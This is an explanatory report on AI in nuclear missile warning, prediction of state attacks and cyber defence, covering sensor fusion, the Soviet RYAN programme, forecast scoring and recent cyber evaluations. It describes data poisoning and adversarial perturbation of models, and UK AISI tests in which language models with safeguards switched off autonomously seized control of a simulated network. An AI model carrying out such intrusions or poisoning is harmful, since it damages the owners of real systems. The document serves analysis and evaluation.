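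Governments may weigh the risks of false alarms and missed attacks differently. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. Richter and Tom report the same contrast in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), citing a review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. Both works draw on the same 2018 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so they are not independent evidence.

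### When two sensors share a mistake

In the example, adding a second, independent sensor raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 91%. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises only to 2%, even though each sensor is as accurate as before. The benefit of dual phenomenology therefore depends almost entirely on the two sensors' errors being independent.

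Independence between sources is hard to guarantee even without AI. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that two sources may not be entirely independent unless analysts fully understand where the uncertainty in each comes from. According to the Nautilus Institute, STRATCOM's warning procedures rely on "stereo" infrared coverage, in which two satellites view the same event. This can rule out a glint that only one satellite sees, but it helps less with a fire or an explosion, because both satellites will correctly detect the heat.

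Machine learning could create a new dependence between sensors. If one model processes both infrared and radar data, a software bug or mislabelled training examples can cause errors in the analysis of both. The model may also learn to rely almost entirely on whichever sensor was more useful in training. An officer would then see an alert that appeared to be based on both sensors but depended almost entirely on one.

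Engineers can avoid some of this by giving each type of sensor its own model and showing the officer both results. But Richter and Tom acknowledge that pooling the data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps the system working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection. However, a single fused verdict makes it harder to trace a warning back to the sensors behind it. Under time pressure, operators might accept a high-confidence verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

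Richter and Tom discuss China, where researchers linked to the military have published several studies on fusing sensor data to recognise ballistic missiles. The two conclude that China probably lacks dual-phenomenology safeguards. The evidence is fairly weak, since engineering papers on missile recognition would not normally set out the rules for launching a nuclear weapon, and Richter and Tom themselves say the question is difficult to judge with high confidence. They suggest that separate algorithms for each type of sensor would be a sign of a safeguard. Even so, two algorithms trained on the same flawed simulation could make the same mistake.

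A fused score can also hide disagreement between sensors, which may be common. Ashton Carter, later US Secretary of Defense, studied the warning system in 1987 and judged that conflicting sensor data were "not an aberration, but the norm", because the sensors were not precise or closely calibrated enough to agree (quoted in Hayes 2018, *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*). Carter thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to raise the same false alarm at once unless they shared a way of failing. But adding too many could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, because the system that processed their data would become more complicated.

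Two alerts can both score 80% on different evidence. In one, the satellite and the radar each report a probable missile. In the other, the satellite reports a missile with certainty, but the radar detects nothing where the missile should be. An officer should be much more suspicious of the second alert, but can tell the two apart only if the display shows the separate readings.

Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the American false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape would contain everything the sensors would report in a real one. But the result would depend on where the AI got its data. In 1979 the simulated attack was in the command centres' computers, while the satellites and radars showed no missiles. A model connected directly to the sensors would have received no data showing an attack,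 but one that took its data from the affected computers would probably have raised the alarm with great confidence.

### When officers already expect an attack

If the assumed base rate of attacks rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the probability that a single sensor's alarm is real rises from about 1% to about 91%, even though the sensor and the alarm are the same.

It is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously during a war than in peacetime. But if a government wrongly believes an attack is imminent, the sensor cannot correct that belief, and the government will find a false alarm about as convincing as a real one.

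NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, according to an account by Bruce Blair cited in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so an intelligence warning and one malfunctioning satellite could have convinced NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way.

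In the worked example, an alarm from the illustrative sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. Raising the base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 because of an intelligence warning multiplies them by about 1,010. This treats the warning as evidence about as strong as the sensor's alarm, which is a strong assumption to make about a judgement of another government's plans.

In a nuclear crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack, because it worried that saboteurs might be responsible. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that the Russian side could send a missile-attack signal based on radar data alone, though it might then apply stricter criteria for identifying a target. Much of this comes from books about Cold War and early post-Cold War practice, and current procedures may be different.

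Software that reads intelligence reports alongside sensor data, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants, could lead an officer to count the same intelligence twice. The model might raise its score because the reports describe a crisis, and an officer who already knows about the crisis might then find the high score especially believable. To prevent this, the display would have to show how much the score depended on the sensor data alone.

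### Training and testing without a real attack

A model has no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to learn from, but there are plenty of recordings of missile launches from tests and conventional wars. A missile's engine gives off much the same heat in a test as in an attack, so a model trained on these recordings could be quite good at recognising a single launch of a familiar type.

New missiles are harder for an AI model to classify. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that engineers may have to supplement real launch data with simulations based on the physics of rocket combustion. These simulations require details of the missile, such as its fuel and thrust, which for a foreign weapon come partly from intelligence. Falcone and colleagues warn that mistaken intelligence would bias the model, and that a model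 trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

Simulated data can also be too clean. If every simulated missile appears against a slightly smoother background than a real one would, the model may learn to recognise the smooth background instead of the missile. It will then do very well in tests that use the same simulator, because the test data have the same flaw. Only data from outside the simulator can reveal the problem, and no such data exist for a large nuclear attack.

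A nuclear missile attack might involve hundreds of launches at once, jammed communications, and explosions that blind or confuse some of the sensors. Carter expected readings to become even less consistent after a real nuclear detonation, which could make it difficult to tell a limited attack from an all-out one. Hruby and Miller use the term "brittle failure" for when an AI system fails catastrophically in conditions that its rules or training data do not cover. Machine learning has advanced greatly since they wrote in 2021, but better models cannot make up for the lack of recordings from a real nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened.

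Weapons and sensors also change gradually. Stengel said that Northrop Grumman would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared, so someone must first notice them. More sensitive satellites pick up more false tracks, so a false-alarm rate measured on the old sensors may not hold for the new ones.

Developers can measure false alarms much better than missed attacks. The Space Force records 6,500 potential events a month, so it collects thousands of harmless tracks in a few weeks. If a system checks 3,000 of them without a false alarm, developers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. They have no similar number of real attacks to test how often it would miss one. Even the false-alarm rate describes only the conditions in which engineers measured it, which so far have been peacetime or other countries' wars.

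An article in War on the Rocks proposes judging AI in nuclear command and control as regulators judge civil nuclear power. Analysts would estimate the probability of an accidental launch for a given combination of AI and other systems, and that probability would have to stay safely below a set limit. This approach would force designers to state their assumptions. But the estimate would rest partly on guesses about how the system behaves in a crisis, which could be easy to overlook when the result is a precise number.

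### Deceiving the sensors

Ordinary tests do not account for an adversary who might try to make the system fail by hiding real missiles or faking an attack. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to prefer hiding an attack, which would leave the other side less time to respond. They think a weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to fake one, perhaps to provoke a war between others.

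Machine learning models are also vulnerable to attack. An adversary who can tamper with the training data may cause a model to learn false patterns, and the developers may not discover this until the model makes a mistake. Researchers have also shown that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a model misclassify it. Hruby and Miller call for rigorous testing against both kinds of attack before any use in nuclear systems, and continuous checks afterwards. In 2021 they judged that the available test methods were at a very early stage.

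These demonstrations weaken the calculation for two sensors, because an adversary can plan for both to fail together. Deceiving an infrared satellite and a radar separately requires two different physical methods, but if one model interprets the data from both, deceiving that model may be enough. The demonstrations do not prove that anyone could fool a missile-warning satellite, which is much harder to reach than a photograph on a researcher's computer.

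### Could AI remove false alarms?

Agahi argues that AI could make false alarms rarer by recognising false tracks, checking infrared signatures and detecting unusual sensor behaviour. The Space Force's proof of concept lends some support to the first. If software removed 80% of the false alarms in the worked example and kept every real one, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from about 1% to about 5%. Officers would have far fewer alarms to examine, but they would still need a second sensor because the filter uses the same infrared data that produced the alarm.

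Experts outside government see similar potential. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which draws on interviews with 32 specialists, lists greater confidence in warnings as one of three main opportunities. It also reports a concern that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if AI and other new technologies undermine the information people rely on. The study records a range of opinions and does not claim a consensus.

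Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that would produce arguments that an alarm is false. Officers such as Stanislav Petrov inspired the proposal. Petrov doubted the Soviet warning of 1983 partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alarms.

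An algorithm would have very few serious false alarms to learn from, and the known ones had quite different causes. It could learn much more from the thousands of routine false tracks, but officers already dismiss those. Petrov's reasoning would also be risky as a fixed rule, since an adversary who learned of it could attack with five missiles. The idea is more promising as a checklist that makes officers consider other explanations, while the algorithm gathers the evidence for each. For example, it could flag that the radar should have detected something by now.

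Agahi argues for detecting faulty sensors because technical failures have caused several false alarms. In the American incidents of 1979 and 1980, however, the sensors worked properly, and the errors came from test software and a communications chip. Monitoring only the sensors would have missed both errors. A simple program that compared the missile count on each display with the sensor readings would have caught them without machine learning.

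Better detection also cannot establish whether a launch is a threat. Agahi points out that this requires understanding the political and military situation, which AI systems may not be able to do. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of trusting AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Choosing targets is a different task from detecting launches, so the case does not indicate how often a warning system would be wrong. It is more relevant to software that would combine intelligence reports with sensor data.

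Fault detection could be most valuable in a crisis, when officers might interpret the loss of a sensor's signal as the first sign of an attack. Software that traced the loss to a failed power supply would give them one less reason to fear an attack. But it would be useful only if it could distinguish ordinary breakdowns from sabotage, and engineers have far fewer examples of sabotage to train it on.

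## Can AI predict that a state is about to attack?

Software can track signs that an attack is becoming more likely, but no good public evidence shows that any AI system can reliably predict a state's decision to attack. Missile-warning software is designed to detect launches that have already happened, whereas predicting an attack requires judging what a few leaders intend, and they may not have decided yet. A prediction can also change the outcome, because governments act on it. The Soviet Union tried to use a computer to predict an attack as early as the 1970s.

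### The Soviet attempt

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model to judge whether the United States was becoming strong enough to strike first. It was part of a programme known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a (surprise) nuclear missile attack. The fullest public description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, partly declassified in 2015.

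Military and economic specialists built the model from about 40,000 weighted pieces of data, based on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. It was not machine learning in the modern sense. It set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of that. The specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and regarded 40 as the danger line. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

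A partly redacted passage of the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no sign that the model was linked to any military plans. The board also could not tell how much the results influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, which reportedly received them every month.

The model could not measure American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became much stronger, so they treated every fall in the Soviet score as a sign of growing danger. The score may have been a fair estimate of relative strength, but it was evidence of a coming attack only if one accepted that assumption. The board suspected that top Soviet leaders found the numbers especially convincing because almost all of these leaders had trained as engineers.

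In early 1981 the KGB estimated, using a computer program, that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, the estimate was like a long-range weather forecast, but the Politburo reacted as if it were a hurricane alert. That May, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He ordered Soviet intelligence to look for signs of it around the world.

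This second part of RYAN relied on people. Under a directive of February 1983, KGB stations had to find out where government leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood was in blood banks, and what church leaders were doing (National Security Archive, 2018). The Archive considers many of these very poor indicators, but thinks others, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed real preparations. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) also covered military, economic and civil-defence activity. The full catalogue had 292 indicators.

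Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, called the programme a "vicious circle". Headquarters in Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming information, even when they did not believe it meant anything. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more. Even an accurate report of a blood drive could add to the false alarm, because headquarters had not asked for signs that nothing was wrong.

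In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer examine East German records of the programme. Fischer finds no evidence that the two intelligence services ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights, as was done with the data in the computer model. The records also do not show how many indicators would have amounted to a warning. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. Others would have appeared during any large NATO exercise, such as Able Archer 83 in November 1983, in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

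How much RYAN added to Soviet fears is disputed. Jones thinks the full catalogue, which included the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, looks more rational than earlier accounts suggested. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, dismissed the programme as window dressing and said it mostly produced regular reports that nobody was about to drop nuclear bombs. The National Security Archive, which takes the war scare seriously, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent during Able Archer. RYAN therefore illustrates how a warning system can reinforce its users' fears, but the evidence does not show that RYAN nearly caused a war.

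Machine learning could fix some of RYAN's faults, since developers could use past cases to estimate how much weight to give each indicator, then test those weights on other cases. But it could still create the same feedback loop. Suppose an agency worries about a neighbour and asks for more reports on its army. Software that counts worrying reports will produce a higher score, even if the army is doing nothing new. If the agency responds by asking for more reports, the score will rise again. To avoid this, developers would have to adjust for how hard the agency was looking, and analysts would have to collect reassuring signs as carefully as alarming ones.

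### What AI could predict in 2025

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) assess newer systems in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of literature, examined commercial tools, and interviewed government officials, academics and people in industry. They do not say how many interviews they held and identify the interviewees only by sector, so it is hard to know how widely any opinion was shared.

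They divide the models into three kinds:

| What the model predicts | Example | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of instability in a country | A risk score on a world map | Years |
| The outcome of an event that is already expected | An election result | Weeks or months |
| The location of events | Where troops might go next | Days to weeks |

For the second kind, the report's text mentions weeks while its summary table gives months, so the windows are only rough guides.

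None of these models quite predicts whether a state is about to attack. A risk score covers a long enough period, but governments may learn little from it that they do not already know. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Denmark will be more stable than Niger. An election forecast depends on plenty of polling and on knowing that there will be an election, but a surprise attack comes without advance notice. Models that predict locations are closest to what a military commander needs, and analysts have used them for Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait, but they work best over a week or less, when troops may already be moving.

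The first of the two main obstacles the report identifies is a shortage of consistent data. Most collections of conflict data contain a few dozen cases, or hundreds at best, while the researchers would like tens of thousands. There have been far fewer invasions than that, so developers would have to include coups, riots and other kinds of unrest, which may have little in common with a planned attack by a state. Weather forecasters have an easier job because even a rare cyclone develops from the same processes as ordinary storms.

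The second obstacle is that leaders' decisions are hard to model. The CIA learned a great deal about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine but never established for certain when President Vladimir Putin decided to go ahead, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Some of its analysts later judged the first half of 2020 most likely. If even the CIA cannot date the decision in hindsight, developers cannot reliably label it in training data. Many outside experts reasoned that an invasion would bring Russia a long war, isolation and sanctions, and wrongly concluded that Putin would not order one.

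Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system at the time could predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably and consistently. Their employers favour wider use of AI in intelligence, which makes this conclusion more credible. Some of the people they interviewed doubted that AI would ever predict wars years ahead or identify the moment one would begin.

The conclusion is now more than a year and a half old, and language models have improved greatly since then. A strong model may need fewer examples of past invasions because it can draw on general knowledge of history and politics, as a human analyst does. But it cannot detect a secret decision that left no trace in its data, or a decision that a leader has not yet made. New tests are needed to measure how much the improvement helps.

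The report recommends a costly three-phase programme, ending in a simulation that would run thousands of times to explore how conflicts might start. It says the models in the second phase need only be "thought-provoking", not accurate. That may be reasonable for an analyst with many other sources and plenty of time, but it would be dangerous if a frightened leader saw a score without those sources, as may have happened with RYAN.

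### How to score a forecast

Testing forecasts requires a way to score probabilities. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of an invasion scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the invasion happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

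A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a company gives an 80% chance of attack in each of ten crises. If eight attacks follow, its average Brier score is 0.16, and its probabilities were about right. If only one attack follows, its average score is 0.58, much worse than if it had said 50% each time. In both cases, the company can point to an attack it predicted with 80% confidence.

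Even the Brier score can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose two forecasters estimate the risk of an attack in each of 200 months, and one attack occurs. The first estimates 1% every month. The second estimates 1% in 196 months and 50% in the other four, which include the month of the attack.

| Forecaster | Months at 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 1% | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Warns four times, correctly once | 4 | 0.0051 |

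The forecaster who never gave a warning scores slightly better, but most governments would prefer the one who did, if they could respond to the three false alarms without making an attack more likely. A test of attack prediction therefore needs to report missed attacks, false alarms and lead times as well as an overall score.

### Language models and forecasting competitions

Researchers have tested language models on large sets of questions about future events. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a new test of AI forecasters, cites these scores from ForecastBench, an earlier test:

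| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best language model without access to crowd forecasts | 0.136 |

The scores are equivalent to missing by about 31, 35 and 37 percentage points on every question. The figures date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how today's models compare with people. They provide a baseline, and they show that language models were already fairly close to the general public in accuracy.

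A model that matched superforecasters on such a test would be useful to an intelligence agency, but a good average score across many kinds of question would not show that it could predict attacks. It might do very well on elections and economic statistics, for which there is plenty of data, and badly on the few questions about war. An adversary planning a surprise attack also tries to hide it, a problem that people forecasting inflation don't face in the same way.

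The model's forecasts might also just reflect what people already think. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, combine the judgements of many traders. *Foresight Arena* estimates that a forecaster's advantage over a busy market will usually be small, around 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. An agency that already follows such markets should therefore check how much the model adds.

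Testing language models on past wars creates another problem, because their training data may include the outcome. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest checking whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the information analysts had at the time. This could work for a model trained only on earlier data. But a chatbot's training data covers both attacks, and instructing it to ignore them is not reliable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), an analysis of models on prediction markets, cites a study of this approach titled *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The safest test is to record a model's forecasts before the events and check them afterwards.

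Conflict researchers have used competitions to compare models more fairly. Every team faces the same task, and the organisers can score the failures as well as the successes. ViEWS, an academic project that forecasts political violence, held one for models of conflict in Africa. The teams mostly used machine learning and statistics, not chatbots.

The ViEWS competition is still weak evidence that AI can predict surprise attacks by states. Most of the wars in Africa have been civil wars or insurgencies, where last month's violence often predicts next month's well. Two countries at peace have no recent violence to predict from. Violence also stays at about the same level in most places from one month to the next, so a model can score well by predicting no change, yet miss the outbreaks that matter most. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that some models may predict changes in one direction better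 than in the other, which an overall score could hide.

### Did AI predict the invasion of Ukraine?

The best-known claim of success comes from Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company. The Associated Press article *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the company used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty, for an unnamed US government client. Rhombus says its software uses more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages, including news and satellite images.

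If the forecast was as described, it would score 0.04, a good result. But the article does not give the forecast's wording, and there appears to be no public copy from before the invasion. The wording matters because "Russia will invade Ukraine" could mean a drive on Kyiv or a few thousand more troops in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed separatists were already fighting. A forecast for the next six months is also a much stronger claim than one with no deadline.

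American officials were already worried in late October 2021, four months before the invasion. At the start of November, President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow to warn Putin against invading. The software's forecast may have been independent, or it may have reflected public reports of other people's concern. Even an independent forecast may not have given the government any new information, although it could have made officials more confident in their own intelligence.

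The most important missing figure is the number of false alarms. Rhombus says it has also alerted government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. But Bajak doesn't report how many warnings the company has issued, how many were wrong, or how many events it missed. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether its warnings are usually right or only occasionally right.

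Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the Ukraine forecast as a "reportedly accurate" prediction that demonstrates AI's advantages, but their source is the same Associated Press report, so they don't independently confirm it. They make a similar claim about Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, but give no accuracy figures. Insurgent attacks are also easier to practise predicting than invasions, because they happen often enough to provide a steady supply of examples.

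A public forecast of the same invasion was specific enough to check. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists a question on which people made forecasts from December 2021. The question defined an invasion as more than 50,000 Russian troops entering Ukraine, including the separatist-held parts of the Donbas but excluding Crimea, even if Ukraine repelled them. The final crowd forecast was 89%, which gave a Brier score of about 0.012.

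The crowd's final forecast does not show that the crowd was better than Rhombus, because it came just before the question closed, when far more was known than in October. But anyone can see what the crowd's question meant, how the probability changed over time, and how it turned out. If Rhombus or its client published the dated forecast along with all the others from that period, outsiders could compare the two fairly.

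A government also needs more than a correct warning of an attack, because it could still prepare for the wrong kind of war. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* argues that analysts foresaw the invasion but were very confident in badly mistaken estimates of the two sides' military strength.

### When a warning prevents the attack

Governments want warnings partly so that they can stop an attack, which makes the warnings harder to score for accuracy. Before the invasion of Ukraine, NATO countries published intelligence about Russia's attempts to create a pretext. NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the countries had hoped to reduce the risk of an invasion (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

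If publication had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, an 80% forecast would have scored 0.64 and looked like a false alarm. He invaded, so the forecast scored 0.04, even though the warnings had failed to prevent the war. Scoring forecasts only on what happened therefore gives a warning that prevents an attack a worse score than one that fails to.

One solution is to make the forecast conditional. An analyst might estimate an 80% chance of attack if the government does nothing, and 50% if it publishes the intelligence and threatens sanctions. But the government can take only one course, so nobody can check the other estimate. Analysts can partly make up for this by also forecasting smaller events that are easier to check, such as whether a particular army unit will move to the border by Friday. However, an accurate forecast of troop movements doesn't prove that the analyst understood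 the leader's intentions.

The same uncertainty can make a bad warning system look successful. A KGB officer in the 1980s could have argued that Soviet vigilance had deterred an American attack. But there would also have been no attack if the Americans had never planned one. Anyone who credits deterrence for a year without an attack needs separate evidence that the other side was preparing one, such as captured plans or testimony from people who took part in the decision.

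### When warning comes before understanding

A warning can also lead a government to act before it knows what the other side is doing, Dennis Phua argues in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. AI can flag unusual military activity within seconds, he writes, but leaders still need time to compare explanations and talk to allies. His example is China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which could have been political signalling, coercion or preparation for war.

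Leaders may take precautions before they conclude that an attack is coming, because moving ships or calling an emergency meeting requires less certainty. The other side sees the ships move and may take precautions of its own. If software correctly flags these new movements, its users might take them as confirmation of the original warning, when they were partly a response to the precautions it prompted.

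Phua offers no case in which AI has caused this, and he does not claim that it has. The argument rests on how crises work in general. He suggests that leaders ask four questions before responding to an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can the government reverse it?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow future options before leaders understand the situation?

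Taking an extra satellite photograph would usually pass this test, but moving nuclear-capable bombers to a forward base might not. Phua accepts that waiting can be the greater risk.

The events of 1983 partly support his argument. During Able Archer, the officers running the exercise saw signs that some Soviet units were going on unusually high alert, and they did not respond. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged that not responding had reduced the risk, but that the officers had relied on instinct, without guidance about what the Soviet activity might mean. Software that flagged the activity and recommended a matching alert might have made the situation worse. But the board was writing with hindsight, and doing nothing would have been a terrible choice if a Soviet attack had been under way.

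If AI gives a government several days' notice of an attack instead of a few hours, leaders have more time to understand the situation, which is the opposite of what Phua fears. That was the appeal of the experiments General VanHerck described in 2021. But Balakrishnan and colleagues worry that policymakers who receive a warning very early will think it does not need their attention yet.

In 1984, American intelligence agencies stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence did not justify such confidence. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was to be correct and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. An explanation with a 20% chance of being right might then deserve more attention than one with a 60% chance, if ignoring it could lead to nuclear war. A language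 model could help draft the explanations, but it should not be the only source of the probabilities.

### Tracking risk without predicting the date

Supporters of AI warning reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a system can be useful without predicting an attack exactly. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare the task to tracking the dry wood in a forest and predicting the path of a fire, without knowing when someone will strike the match. The experts they consulted saw the most promise in tracking signs of risk more accurately and quickly working out the possible consequences after a shock.

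This claim is more modest than Rhombus's and more plausible. An agency cannot watch every country closely, but software could detect unusual troop movements in a neglected region and direct an analyst there. A mistake would usually waste only a few hours. Analysts could also check every week whether the movements the software reported were real, instead of waiting years for a war to test it.

But RYAN tracked indicators too, so it matters which indicators a system includes and what its users do with them. A system that tracks the risk of war should also record reassuring evidence, such as troops returning to barracks, soldiers going on leave, or a working hotline between the two capitals. Balakrishnan and colleagues found very little such data in a form suitable for training AI. Until someone collects it, developers will have much more material for teaching a model how crises get worse than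 how they calm down.

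## Can AI warn of cyber attacks and respond to them?

AI can help defenders find software flaws and sort through alerts, but there is little public evidence that it can reliably identify who is behind an intrusion or what they plan to do next. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, leaders most need to know those two things. Cyber defence involves forecasting which flaws attackers will use, detecting intrusions, identifying who is responsible, and responding, though officials often speak of it as one job. A tool that does one of these tasks well may be useless for the others.

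### What the Five Eyes predicted

In a joint statement of 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber-security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that the most advanced AI models would fundamentally transform both cyber attack and defence within months rather than years.

The Five Eyes agencies mostly gave business leaders standard advice: to install security updates faster, restrict access, replace unsupported systems and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that these steps "are not new". They said AI could help organisations find flaws earlier, monitor unusual behaviour and respond faster, but did not mention attribution.

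OODA Loop's news brief *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* called the statement "light on details". The criticism is fair because the agencies gave no figures or test results and did not describe any attack that AI would make possible, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. Some coverage was more dramatic than the statement. The Decoder, an AI news site, cited the Guardian in reporting that models able to take down governments were only months away, which the agencies had not said.

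Evidence from the next five months is mixed. In September, software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen more exploitation of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

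Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new. These reports do not necessarily conflict, because criminals who switch to AI tools add to the number of AI-assisted attacks but not to the total. By late November there was public evidence that AI was making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, a smaller change than the transformation the agencies had predicted.

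### The British tests on simulated networks

The strongest evidence for the prediction came on 1 December 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had tested whether three OpenAI language models could find their own way through Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Each model had to gain administrative control of the network's research section without human help.

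| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold out for much longer.

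In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through an easier, weakly defended AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes progress since then as rapid.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

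- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Software protected individual computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates issued since September.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. AISI notes that few companies still work without cloud services. Classified military networks are more likely to, so this limitation may matter less for them, but they often have security staff and no direct internet connection.

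The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 25%, by the same rule of thumb used for the missile-tracking software. More importantly, all twelve runs were on one network, so they give little idea of how many other well-defended networks the model could break into.

Another evaluator found clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. The two evaluators' results are compatible, since a model can be excellent at breaking into a company network and still fail against the most difficult targets.

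### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

Forecasting works much better for attacks on software flaws than for wars because there are far more examples to learn from. The best-known system is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) says its inputs include the flaw's age, the software's maker, online discussion and whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw. The scores are public, but the underlying data and model are not.

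Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, counted about 12,000 flaws with evidence of exploitation each month, around 4% of all the flaws then on record. That base rate is far higher than the one for nuclear attack, so developers can check thousands of predictions every month. EPSS's developers say version 5, released in June 2026, is 23% better than version 4 (Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*).

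The scoring system still misses many exploited flaws. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a test on 28,377 flaws in which defenders who acted only on those scoring above 8.8% would have caught 48.89% of the exploited ones. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) notes that scores can change sharply as new information arrives.

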